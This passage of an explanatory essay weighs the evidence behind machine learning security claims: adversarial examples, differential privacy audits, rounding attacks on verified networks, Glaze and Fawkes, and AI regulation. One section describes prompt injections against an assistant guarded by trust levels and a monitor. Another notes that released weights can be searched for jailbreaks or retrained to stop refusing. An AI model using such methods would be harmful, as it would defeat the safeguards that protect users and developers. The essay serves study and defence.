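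| Any input with the required content or function | A spammer writes a new advertisement, or a criminal rewrites a malicious program |
| Any input at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Researchers looked for a real product or service whose attackers had to make their changes unnoticeable, and found none. Attackers often benefit from subtlety but can usually succeed without it. For example, people watching a pirated boxing match will put up with odd cropping. Similarly, someone who plants a prompt injection on a web page can usually write anything, as long as it seems normal if people also read the page.

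Papers on small adversarial changes to inputs often use the example of an altered stop sign that makes a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker who knows nothing about machine learning could knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, and that cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Glasses that fool only a camera are of little use to an intruder who must also fool a guard.

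Gilmer and colleagues also describe an attacker who submits ordinary, unmodified pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. If the classifier's error rate is $q$, this takes $1/q$ attempts on average. A defence that raises the error rate from 5% to 10% would cut the average from 20 attempts to 10. These rates are invented, but many of the defences they reviewed did increase errors on ordinary pictures.

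Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's own authors, disagreed with his colleagues about how to weigh those errors. In his view it matters how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error, and how often attackers turn up at all. Suppose that a share $a$ of inputs comes from attackers. Let $c_D$ and $r_D$ be the defended model's accuracy on ordinary and attacked inputs, and $c_U$ and $r_U$ the same for the undefended model. The defence improves overall accuracy when

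$$(1-a)\,c_D+a\,r_D>(1-a)\,c_U+a\,r_U.$$

For one defence, the break-even point was $a=7.1\%$. That figure relies on accuracy against one particular attack, so a stronger attack would raise it.

The most telling experiment tested the best defence then known for handwritten digits. Many researchers had tried and failed to break it within its stated limit, which let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit and changed only the background, leaving every digit legible, and the defence failed every time. They also drew a single line across the picture at a random angle, which needed no knowledge of the model. It took a median of six attempts to make the classifier fail.

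### A necessary condition that researchers can measure

Supporters of the small-change model can reply that resisting small changes is necessary, even if it isn't enough. An attacker who may make any change that preserves a picture's content can also make small ones, so a classifier that small changes can fool is at least as vulnerable to this attacker. Small changes are also convenient to study, because nobody has to check each altered picture by eye. Goodfellow and two co-authors proposed them as a toy problem, hoping that the solution would carry over to harder ones.

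According to Gilmer and colleagues, robustness to the permitted changes has mostly not carried over to other changes, because the best solutions train directly against the permitted ones. The reply is still correct about the worst case. It gives developers a good reason to distrust a classifier that fails the test, but only a weak reason to trust one that passes, especially if the classifier has become less accurate on ordinary pictures as a result. A car maker worried about vandals with spanners also does not have to meet the condition first.

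Gilmer and colleagues suggest a different test, in which developers leave whole families of input changes, such as rotations or added lines, out of training and try them only afterwards. This imitates an attacker who thinks of something new. They admit that the test would not be conclusive, since random changes usually do less damage than optimised ones.

Their taxonomy covers what attackers can do but treats what they know only briefly, as white-box or black-box access. In *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) formalise this knowledge by representing each piece of it as an oracle, a device that answers queries. One oracle dominates another if the attacker could efficiently compute the second one's answers from the first one's. For example, a model's scores dominate its labels, because the label is the class with the highest score. Some kinds of knowledge cannot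 be ordered this way. Neither the training data nor query access to the model dominates the other, because an attacker with only one of them cannot reproduce what the other provides.

This lets researchers see which results are comparable. A guarantee against an attacker who sees the scores also covers one who sees only labels, but not necessarily one who has the training data. When Fenaux and Kerschbaum classified published attacks on image classifiers in this way, they found that knowledge of the model mattered most. But attackers without it could do almost as well if they knew enough about the training data or training process. So a company that keeps its model secret but trains it on public data may get less protection than it expects.

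They were less successful in formalising what counts as an unnoticeable attack. Their definition compares how often a "human-like distinguisher" flags altered inputs with how often it flags ordinary ones, but nobody can write down a function that reproduces human perception.

### A correct proof and a faulty program

Differential privacy has a threat model that is easier to defend, because it does not restrict how the attacker analyses the output. A randomised training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and every set $A$ of possible outputs,

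$$\Pr[M(D)\in A]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in A]+\delta.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. If both are 0, the record makes no difference. With $\varepsilon=0.21$, the probability of a result with the record is at most $e^{0.21}\approx1.23$ times its probability without the record, plus $\delta$.

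The inequality also limits membership inference. If an attacker wrongly identifies a record as training data at a rate $\text{FPR}$ and correctly identifies it at a rate $\text{TPR}$, then

$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta.$$

An auditor can use this in reverse. If an attack does better than the inequality allows, the claimed $\varepsilon$ must be wrong.

In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues audited the published code of Backpropagation Clipping, a training method. Its designers had reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, with $\varepsilon=0.21$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, which beat the previous state of the art by a factor of about 30.

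The auditors trained 100,000 models on the 60,000 MNIST digits and another 100,000 on the same digits plus one extra picture. They gave this picture a wrong label and a small checkerboard in the corner to make it stand out. They guessed that a model had been trained on the picture if its loss, which measures how badly it predicted the picture's label, was below 2.64. They had chosen the picture and the cut-off using separate models, which they discarded so that lucky choices would not distort the result.

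The guess was right for 4,922 of the models trained with the picture and wrong for 174 of those trained without it. After allowing for chance, the auditors could be almost certain that the true rates were at least 4.491% and at most 0.274%. This gives

$$\varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{0.04491-0.00001}{0.00274}\approx2.79,$$

more than ten times the claimed value. If $\varepsilon$ had really been 0.21, a false positive rate of 0.274% would have allowed a true positive rate of only about 0.34%. The auditors needed so many models only to get a high lower bound. They estimate that 1,000 models and about eight hours on one graphics processor would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence.

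The mistake was in the code. Private training hides each example's influence by adding noise in proportion to the sensitivity, which is the most that one example can change the calculation. The program averaged losses over batches of 4,096 examples, so each example's contribution was already divided by 4,096 when the program limited its size to 0.01. The sensitivity was therefore 0.01, but the code divided that figure by 4,096 and added 4,096 times too little noise. With the right amount, the model was considerably less accurate, so the remarkable result had depended on the bug.

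Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other private training code. They quote the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about one of his own programs: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it."

### Thirteen more violations

An audit can refute a privacy claim but cannot confirm it. Tramèr and colleagues note that if the image they chose had not revealed a violation, another image might have. Audits that use less computation may also miss more. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) examines methods that train only one model, and cites experiments in which the lower bounds from these methods did not seem to reach the true privacy loss for some algorithms.

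Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, examine the program's internal steps instead. Their tool runs the code on one data set and records every noisy result, then runs it on a data set that differs in one record, using the recorded results in place of new ones. Any step that should depend only on those results must behave identically in both runs. If it doesn't, private data has leaked into it. The tool also checks that the inputs to each noise-adding step differ between runs by no more than the declared sensitivity.

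Suppose a program counts records, doubles the count and declares a sensitivity of 1. One extra record changes the doubled count by 2, so the tool reports an error after two runs. An auditor who saw only the noisy output would need many runs to notice the error.

The researchers audited 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 privacy violations. One program cleaned the data and then calculated its result from the uncleaned version. Another used two private procedures on the same column but counted the privacy loss from only one, so it reported $\varepsilon$ when the true loss was $2\varepsilon$. A third used the wrong sensitivity. The designers' original research code had the right one, and someone appears to have introduced the error when moving the code to a new package. The audit stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so there may be more. It found nothing wrong in several other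 libraries, including Google's.

Some errors came from an ambiguous definition of data sets that "differ in one record", which can mean that someone added a record or that someone replaced one. If each person contributes a number between $-C$ and $C$ to a total, adding a record changes the total by at most $C$, but replacing one can change it by $2C$. If a proof uses one meaning and a program uses the other, each can look correct on its own.

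Cebere and colleagues conclude that correct mathematics is "necessary but not sufficient". Formal tools can check the program as well as the algorithm, but developers usually have to rewrite their code in a specialised language to use them, and few do. The researchers recommend using established libraries that allow only vetted operations.

### Rounding errors in verified networks

A neural network verifier can have a similar problem even when the training code is correct. Verifiers usually reason about exact real numbers, while computers round the result of every operation. The order of the operations affects the rounding, so two programs that run the same network can give slightly different scores.

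Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to attack verified networks. They took a picture that a verifier had certified as safe against small changes and dimmed it until the verifier could only just certify it. They then used the verifier to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to a mistake. Finally, they made tiny random adjustments to the changed picture until a rounding error caused the network to misclassify it.

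They tried this on 64 pictures and five standard ways of running the network. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a permitted change that fooled the network even though the verifier had ruled out any such change. All five ways failed at least once, and the one with the largest rounding errors failed in 32 of its 64 cases.

For a fixed network, the practical danger seems small. The attack works on pictures where the certificate only just holds, so an attacker who slightly exceeded the limit would probably succeed anyway. An attacker who supplies the network is more worrying. Jia and Rinard built a network that magnified rounding errors, and a second verifier, which had refused to certify the dimmed pictures, wrongly certified this network as robust. A company that accepted outside models based on such certificates could install one that an attacker had designed to fail.

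Verifying a slightly larger set of changes than necessary does not restore the guarantee, because nobody has proved how large the rounding errors can be. Exact arithmetic would probably be too slow. A verifier can instead allow for the worst possible rounding, but its result then holds only for particular software and hardware. Another remedy is to restrict the network to coarse steps, so that rounding to the nearest step removes the errors completely. Jia and Rinard note that there is much less research on training such networks than on training ordinary ones.

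Both kinds of failure have a fairly good answer. The privacy claim included a number that an auditor could refute in a few hours, and the investigation led to a specific line of reasoning in the code. The informally analysed privacy defences discussed earlier made no claim that precise.

### Properties that are easy to state

A correct program with a correct proof may still guarantee the wrong thing. Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect what a model reveals. If a differentially private study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can still raise a smoker's premium, whether or not that smoker took part. The guarantee also weakens when a secret appears in several records. With $\delta=0$, one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, and applying this bound once for each of $k$ records gives $e^{k\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon=0.21$,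 the limit is about 1.23 for a single record and 67 for a secret repeated in 20 records.

Dongol could define relative security for agents because "leaks nothing beyond what the reference agent leaks" concerns messages that an attacker can observe. Rando and colleagues stress that nobody has a comparable definition of "is not harmful". Gilmer and colleagues describe the same difficulty with pictures, since no known function decides whether a change preserves a picture's content, and the best approximations use neural networks, the kind of system being tested. Goodfellow and Papernot raise the possibility that no model will ever be fully robust and accurate, in which case there would be nothing to verify.

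Designers who cannot prove that an assistant will never do harm can still prove a narrower property, such as that it will never transfer money to an account outside an approved list. Such a proof is valuable when the harm requires a specific action. It helps much less when the text itself is harmful, as when a chat assistant gives dangerous instructions or a summary misleads its reader.

### The older dispute in cryptography

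Cryptographers have debated similar questions for two decades. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, first circulated in 2004, Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that the theorem-and-proof style often has limited relevance to whether a cryptographic system is secure, and that papers written in it can mislead readers.

One of their examples was OAEP, a widely used way of preparing messages for encryption. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published it in 1994 with a security proof. Experts relied on that proof for years, until Victor Shoup showed in 2001 that it did not establish the strong form of security they had thought it did. Other researchers soon found a new proof for the most common use of OAEP, and it remained in use.

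Koblitz and Menezes also objected to weak bounds. A typical proof shows that anyone who breaks the system could use the attack to solve a hard mathematical problem. Suppose the problem takes $2^{80}$ steps and converting the attack into a solution multiplies the work by $2^{40}$. The proof then guarantees only that breaking the system takes at least about $2^{40}$ steps, which an ordinary computer can manage, so the theorem is true but offers no useful protection. Similarly, in machine learning, Goodfellow and Papernot mention that statistical guarantees about test error are often too conservative for engineers to use.

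Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that the critique rested on philosophical mistakes and misconceptions about the field. The standard textbook by Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell gives a more conciliatory defence. They accept that a proof is irrelevant if its definition does not fit the real attacker, but point out that anyone who wants to break a system with a proof has to exploit either the definition or an assumption, so cryptographers can focus on improving those.

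The criticisms apply better to machine learning than the defence does. Cryptographers can rely on a few hard problems that many people have tried to solve, and they can usually say exactly what counts as a break. People who prove properties of learned models often have neither advantage.

### Assumptions that others can test

The best argument for formal models is that they confine doubt to a list of assumptions, which people can test one at a time. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, preprint, July 2026) applies this approach to a system that reads untrusted text, proving one boundary and measuring the rest.

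The system gives each input a trust level based on its source. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web content. A simple program outside the language model, called the monitor, chooses the task from the highest-ranking instruction. When the system combines inputs, the result gets the lowest of their trust levels. The monitor permits an action only if the inputs that control the action have a high enough trust level.

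Because there are only a few levels, a computer could check the rules for 8,729 configurations of inputs, and it found none in which untrusted text changed the task or authorised an action. A short argument extends the result to longer chains of inputs. The proof holds however the model behaves, provided that the operator, the component that assigns the levels, the monitor and the component that carries out actions can all be trusted. A tester therefore knows to check, for instance, whether an outsider's text could ever receive the user's level.

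Shkolnikov also tried 12 attacks aimed at triggering an action, and none worked. Twelve failures alone are consistent with a true success rate of up to 22% at 95% confidence, so the claim depends almost entirely on the proof and its assumptions.

The proof does not cover the answer's text. To protect it, the model first rewrites untrusted material as plain facts without commands, and the system labels each block of text with its trust level. On a static attack set, this raised the share of injections stopped from 27% to 94%. One attack that got through made the model answer with a haiku instead of a summary. That was harmless, but a user might act on a summary that an attacker had distorted less obviously.

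The measured defence stopped 87% of adaptive attacks in the worst case. That figure comes from only 30 scenarios, with a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 95%, so the estimate is too imprecise to determine how much adaptation helped. Shkolnikov designed these attacks himself and used a single model with 26 billion parameters. He invites others to attack the system, which is sensible because outsiders have often broken defences that the designers could not.

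A list of assumptions helps only if it is complete. Jia and Rinard attacked verifiers whose designers had assumed exact arithmetic, and researchers had rarely discussed what would happen without it. Jia and Rinard ask designers of verifiers that allow for rounding to specify which software and hardware their results apply to, so that users can check whether the guarantee covers the system they run.

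## How much evidence is needed before deployment

Developers can leave some of the checking until after release, when they watch for attacks and repair whatever fails. This is called reactive security, as opposed to proactive security, in which they look for possible attacks and deal with them before release. If developers can notice a failure within hours and fix it for everyone, it matters much less whether the original evidence was an argument, a test or a proof.

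### Release, watch and patch

Reactive security works particularly well for spam and malware filters. If a new kind of spam gets through on Monday, the developer can label some examples, retrain the filter and block the rest on Tuesday. The delay does little harm, since people only have to delete some junk mail. Biggio and Roli consider reactive strategies more convenient and effective in some applications than purely proactive ones. Defenders can also collect new spam and malware with honeypots, which are online services left vulnerable on purpose.

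*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) even gives a proof in favour of reacting. It models an attacker who breaks into an organisation in several steps, such as taking over a web server and then reaching the database behind it. The defender divides a fixed budget $B$ among the steps, and spending money on a step makes it more expensive for the attacker. A proactive defender knows every possible step and what it would earn the attacker, but has to commit to one division of the budget. A reactive defender starts out knowing neither, and after each attack moves some money towards the steps the attacker used, based on all past attacks rather than just the latest one.

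Suppose there are $m$ steps, and each unit of budget spent on a step adds one unit to the attacker's cost there. After $T$ attacks, the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender is higher than against the best proactive defender by at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{2T}}+\frac{B(\ln m+1)}{T}.$$

With ten steps, this is about 14% of the budget after 100 attacks and under 4% after 1,000.

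Real planners seldom know as much as the one in the theorem. If only one of an attacker's ten possible targets is valuable, a planner who doesn't know which one has to divide the budget evenly, so the valuable target gets a tenth of it. A reactive defender learns from the attacks which target is valuable, and spends nothing defending against attacks that never happen.

The result holds only if the defender can see the attacks, survive them and move resources cheaply. A spam filter's developer can usually do all three. Barth and colleagues warn against relying on reaction where an attack could be catastrophic, because the defender would have no chance to apply what it learned.

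Their model concerns a security budget, so it supports the case for retraining a filter only by analogy. Retraining also lets attackers corrupt the filter through its training data, as the dictionary attack on SpamBayes showed. Proactive testing helps even a defender who expects to patch. Biggio and colleagues argue that it forces attackers to put more time, skill and resources into each new attack, so the system stays secure for longer between repairs.

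### Photographs that nobody can patch

Cloaking tools make small changes to a photograph or artwork before its owner publishes it. The changes are meant to be almost invisible to people but stop a machine learning model from learning the owner's face or style. Once somebody has downloaded a copy, the owner can't change it, so a better version of the tool can't protect that copy.

Fawkes, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in July 2020, had 500,000 downloads by April 2021. It targets companies that collect photographs from the web to identify people. Such a company uses a model $g$ to turn each labelled photograph into a list of numbers. Given a new photograph $x$, the system finds the stored photograph $x'$ with the smallest distance

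$$\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert_2$$

and returns that person's name. Cloaking changes the stored photographs so that their numbers no longer resemble those of the user's real face. An ordinary picture from a security camera should then match somebody else.

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on photographs of 530 celebrities. Cloaking worked well against an older model, which misidentified cloaked users 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected users.

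But anyone can run these tools, including the company. The researchers cloaked photographs of half the celebrities and trained the model to recognise the cloaked and original versions as the same person. The model then made no more mistakes on people who had used the tools than on anyone else. They also trained a detector that found 99.8% of cloaked photographs, and 99.8% of the photographs it flagged were cloaked.

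A company that knows nothing about cloaking can still defeat it by waiting for better face recognition models. The first version of Fawkes worked only against the model it targeted. An update in April 2021 fooled its new target every time, but failed against MagFace, a model published a month earlier. LowKey worked against MagFace, but not against a face recogniser that the researchers built from CLIP, an OpenAI image model released in the same month as LowKey.

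The most relevant experiment tested whether the update could repair the earlier failure. The researchers cloaked half of a user's photographs with the old version of Fawkes and half with the new one. The model's error rate was 6%, compared with 100% for the same model when the new version cloaked all the photographs. The company needs only some usable photographs to recognise a person, and those cloaked with the old version were still usable.

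A cloak therefore has to defeat every later model for as long as the person's face stays recognisable, which can easily be ten years. If new models had a 20% chance of defeating it each year (an invented figure), the chance that it would last ten years would be

$$0.8^{10}\approx11\%.$$

The experiments used tidy collections of photographs and one cloaked user at a time, which may have made recognition easier than it is in practice. But they counted only the system's first guess, while police might look through fifty candidates. Even a perfect cloak would come too late for many people, because uncloaked photographs of them are already online.

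Ben Zhao, one of the developers of Fawkes, told the University of Chicago's computer science department that he expected short-term countermeasures but thought such tools would remain important in the long run. His colleague Emily Wenger, whom the department also quotes, sees them as filling a gap between what the law allows and what people want. That gap is a good reason to want such a tool, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues show that updating the tool in response to countermeasures is not enough, because a user can protect each photograph only once, and they recommend legislation instead.

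### Artists' tools and their makers' reply

Zhao's group also developed Glaze, which alters artworks to prevent style mimicry. A forger can copy an artist's style by fine-tuning an image generator on a few of their pictures. Glaze changes the pictures so that the generator encodes, say, a realistic charcoal portrait as something closer to an abstract painting. *Glaze* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, reported that 92% of surveyed artists found the changes small and that artists judged the tool successful at disrupting mimicry.

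Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two other tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. For each of ten artists, they fine-tuned one generator on protected pictures and another on unprotected ones, then gave both the same ten prompts. Five people compared each pair of results for quality and style. These raters would prefer the picture based on protected art half the time if protection made no difference, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

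Glaze did worse than expected even when nobody tried to remove it. In tests with a standard fine-tuning program, people preferred the picture based on protected art over the one based on unprotected art about 30% of the time, although Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10%. Adding random noise to the protected art and rebuilding the picture with an upscaling model raised the median rate across artists above 40% for Glaze and the two other tools tested.

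A stronger evaluation could have found this weakness before release, because the necessary software already existed. Glaze's developers had tested a close variant of the attack that compressed the picture instead of adding noise, but it was much less effective because the upscaling model had learned to remove noise rather than compression artifacts.

*A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), written by Glaze's developers, had already reported several limitations of the IMPRESS removal method, including poor results for artists whom the generator did not already know well. Hönig and colleagues checked the noise method for this last problem and found that it worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%).

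The study is also limited by its judges, who were online workers because most of the artists the researchers approached did not want to take part. It included only ten artists, so it gives a rough picture of how much protection varies, though it clearly varied a lot. An artist has no way to check whether their style is one of the vulnerable ones.

The Glaze Project published a reply confirming, from its tests, that the method had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. It objected that the method often damages the picture, especially faces and textured art, although the researchers' own code produced better pictures than the Project's first reconstruction of the method. The Project then released version 2.1, which resists the method better.

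It disagreed more fundamentally about whether imperfect tools are worth releasing. It argued that artists suffer harm every day, and that people value spam filters and antivirus programs even though these come with no guarantee about the future. It also argued that artists understand that the struggle is ongoing and will protect their pictures again when necessary.

The comparison with spam filters fails for pictures that have already been copied. An updated spam filter protects all the mail that arrives afterwards, but Glaze 2.1 can't protect a picture that a forger downloaded with the first version's protection. The Project's case for temporary protection is stronger. An artist who has to show work online to sell it loses little by using Glaze, apart from some image quality, and may deter a forger who makes no special effort. Hönig and colleagues are more worried about artists who publish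 only because they trust the tool, since they may be worse off than if it didn't exist.

How a tool's makers describe it therefore matters a lot. The Glaze Project warns on its website that Glaze is "not a permanent solution" and that a future algorithm could expose previously protected art. On the same page, it assures artists that adding noise doesn't break Glaze, which is hard to reconcile with the results.

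By 2025, Glaze and its companion NightShade together had almost nine million downloads. NightShade is designed to corrupt the training of models that use an artist's work. The University of Cambridge reported that a new method, LightShed, identified NightShade-protected images with 99.98% accuracy and removed the protection. LightShed learns what the alterations look like from publicly available examples, much as the face recognisers learned to recognise faces altered by Fawkes. Its creators hope to help improve the tools, but any improvement will again protect only new copies.

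### Released weights and leaked data

A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, faces the same difficulty, because they can publish a safer version later but can't recall the old one. Anyone with a copy can search for jailbreaks with white-box access and no monitoring, or retrain the model until it stops refusing. But a company that runs the model on its own servers can add a filter overnight or close an attacker's account.

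A leak of training data is at least as hard to repair. If a hospital had shared scans disguised with InstaHide, the attack that later broke the scheme could have exposed its patients, whatever the hospital did afterwards. A hospital that discovers a bug in its differentially private training can fix it and retrain the model, but that won't protect patients from anyone who kept the old model. The hospital may not learn of an attack, because someone working on a private copy leaves no trace in its logs.

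### What an evaluation is worth

A developer can compare the cost of an evaluation with the loss it might prevent. Let $q$ be the chance that the system has a serious flaw, $d$ the chance that the evaluation finds the flaw if there is one, and $S$ the loss the developer saves by finding it before release instead of afterwards. An evaluation with cost $C$ is worthwhile when

$$q\,d\,S>C.$$

The numbers that follow are illustrative. With $q=0.5$, $d=0.8$ and $S=\$1$ million, the evaluation is worth up to $400,000. If early discovery would save only $20,000, it is worth up to $8,000. If the evaluation costs $50,000, the developer should run it in the first case. In the second, the developer should skip it, release the system, and then monitor and patch it.

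The value of $S$ depends heavily on whether patching works. Suppose a flaw causes $2,000 of harm a day. If the developer of an online filter would notice and repair it in three days, finding it early saves $6,000, and the evaluation is worth up to $2,400. If the same flaw is in published weights and people exploit it for two years, finding it early saves $1.46 million, and the evaluation is worth up to $584,000.

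The value of an evaluation also depends on how many weak defences it catches. A fixed test that 90% of weak defences pass has $d=0.1$. Even with $1 million at stake, it is worth at most $50,000, an eighth of the value of the better evaluation.

The rule also helps a developer decide when to stop testing. If the evaluation with $d=0.8$ finds nothing, the chance of a serious flaw falls from 50% to

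$$\frac{0.5\times0.2}{0.5\times0.2+0.5}\approx17\%.$$

A second evaluation, equally good and independent of the first, is then worth up to about $133,000. If it also finds nothing, a third is worth about $31,000. At $50,000 each, the developer should pay for the second but not the third. In practice, testers who use similar attacks tend to miss the same weaknesses, so a second evaluation is most useful if different people do it with different methods.

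The rule assumes that the developer acts on what the testers find. $C$ should include the cost of delaying the release. The rule is a poor guide when the possible loss is enormous and nobody can estimate $q$, because the answer then depends on a guess.

Developers may also ignore losses that fall on other people. If a developer would bear only 5% of the $1 million loss, the first evaluation is worth $20,000 to the developer but $400,000 to everyone combined. A developer that counts only its own losses would not pay $50,000 for it. This is a reason for governments to require some evidence instead of leaving the choice to developers.

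### What institutions ask for

As of October 2026, the requirements differ considerably in what developers must show. The table compares two articles of the European Union's AI Act, the UK AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, safety cases (structured arguments supported by evidence) and an Illinois law, SB 315.

| Requirement | Stated threat model | Adaptive testing | Outside testers | Binding |
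|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | No, but it names kinds of attack | Not specified | Not required by this article | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Not expressly | Adversarial testing, but not expressly adaptive | Optional | Yes, since August 2025 |
| UK institute's principles | Yes | Developer chooses the tests | Encouraged | No |
| Safety case | Yes, if it concerns attackers | When the argument depends on it | Depends on who reviews it | Only if a regulator or contract requires one |
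| Illinois SB 315 | Depends on the developer's framework | Depends on the developer's framework | Independent auditors | Yes, with audits from January 2028 |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't prescribe a test for meeting these requirements. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

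Article 55 applies to general-purpose models that the law classes as posing systemic risk. Since 2 August 2025, their providers have had to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods and to carry out and document adversarial testing. The article doesn't mention adaptive attacks, though a provider could reasonably conclude that state-of-the-art testing includes them. The provider's own staff may do the testing.

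Under the UK principles, which are voluntary, developers should provide more detail. They should first state what misuse their safeguards must prevent and which attackers the safeguards must withstand. They should then collect evidence, plan how to reassess the safeguards after release, and explain why the evidence and the plan are together sufficient. Monitoring and patching can therefore be part of the case for release, but developers should justify relying on them.

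A safety case extends this kind of reasoning to a whole system. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. For an email assistant, the main claim might be that no outsider can use a prompt injection to obtain private messages. A proof could show that the monitor blocks sending after the assistant has read untrusted text. Code tests could support the assumption that every tool call goes through the monitor, and testers could use adaptive attacks to look for other ways to extract messages. A drill could show that staff can shut the assistant down within an hour. Each piece of evidence supports a particular claim, so a reviewer can see what would fail if any piece turned out to be wrong. The argument connecting the pieces is still partly informal, and someone who wants to release the product has an incentive to overlook its gaps.

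Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and transparency duties on large AI developers, and the first of them to require an annual independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reporting to verification. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit requirement begins a year later.

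Many of the main duties apply to developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, they must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks and use third-party evaluations. They must also publish a transparency report before they deploy a new model.

According to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*, the audit checks whether the developer has complied with its own framework. An auditor can therefore catch a developer that promised adaptive testing and didn't do it. But if the developer promised only to test against a static attack set, a clean audit would be weak evidence that the model withstands attackers who adapt. And because the audits are annual, a developer could publish a model's weights months before an auditor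 examines how well it followed its framework.
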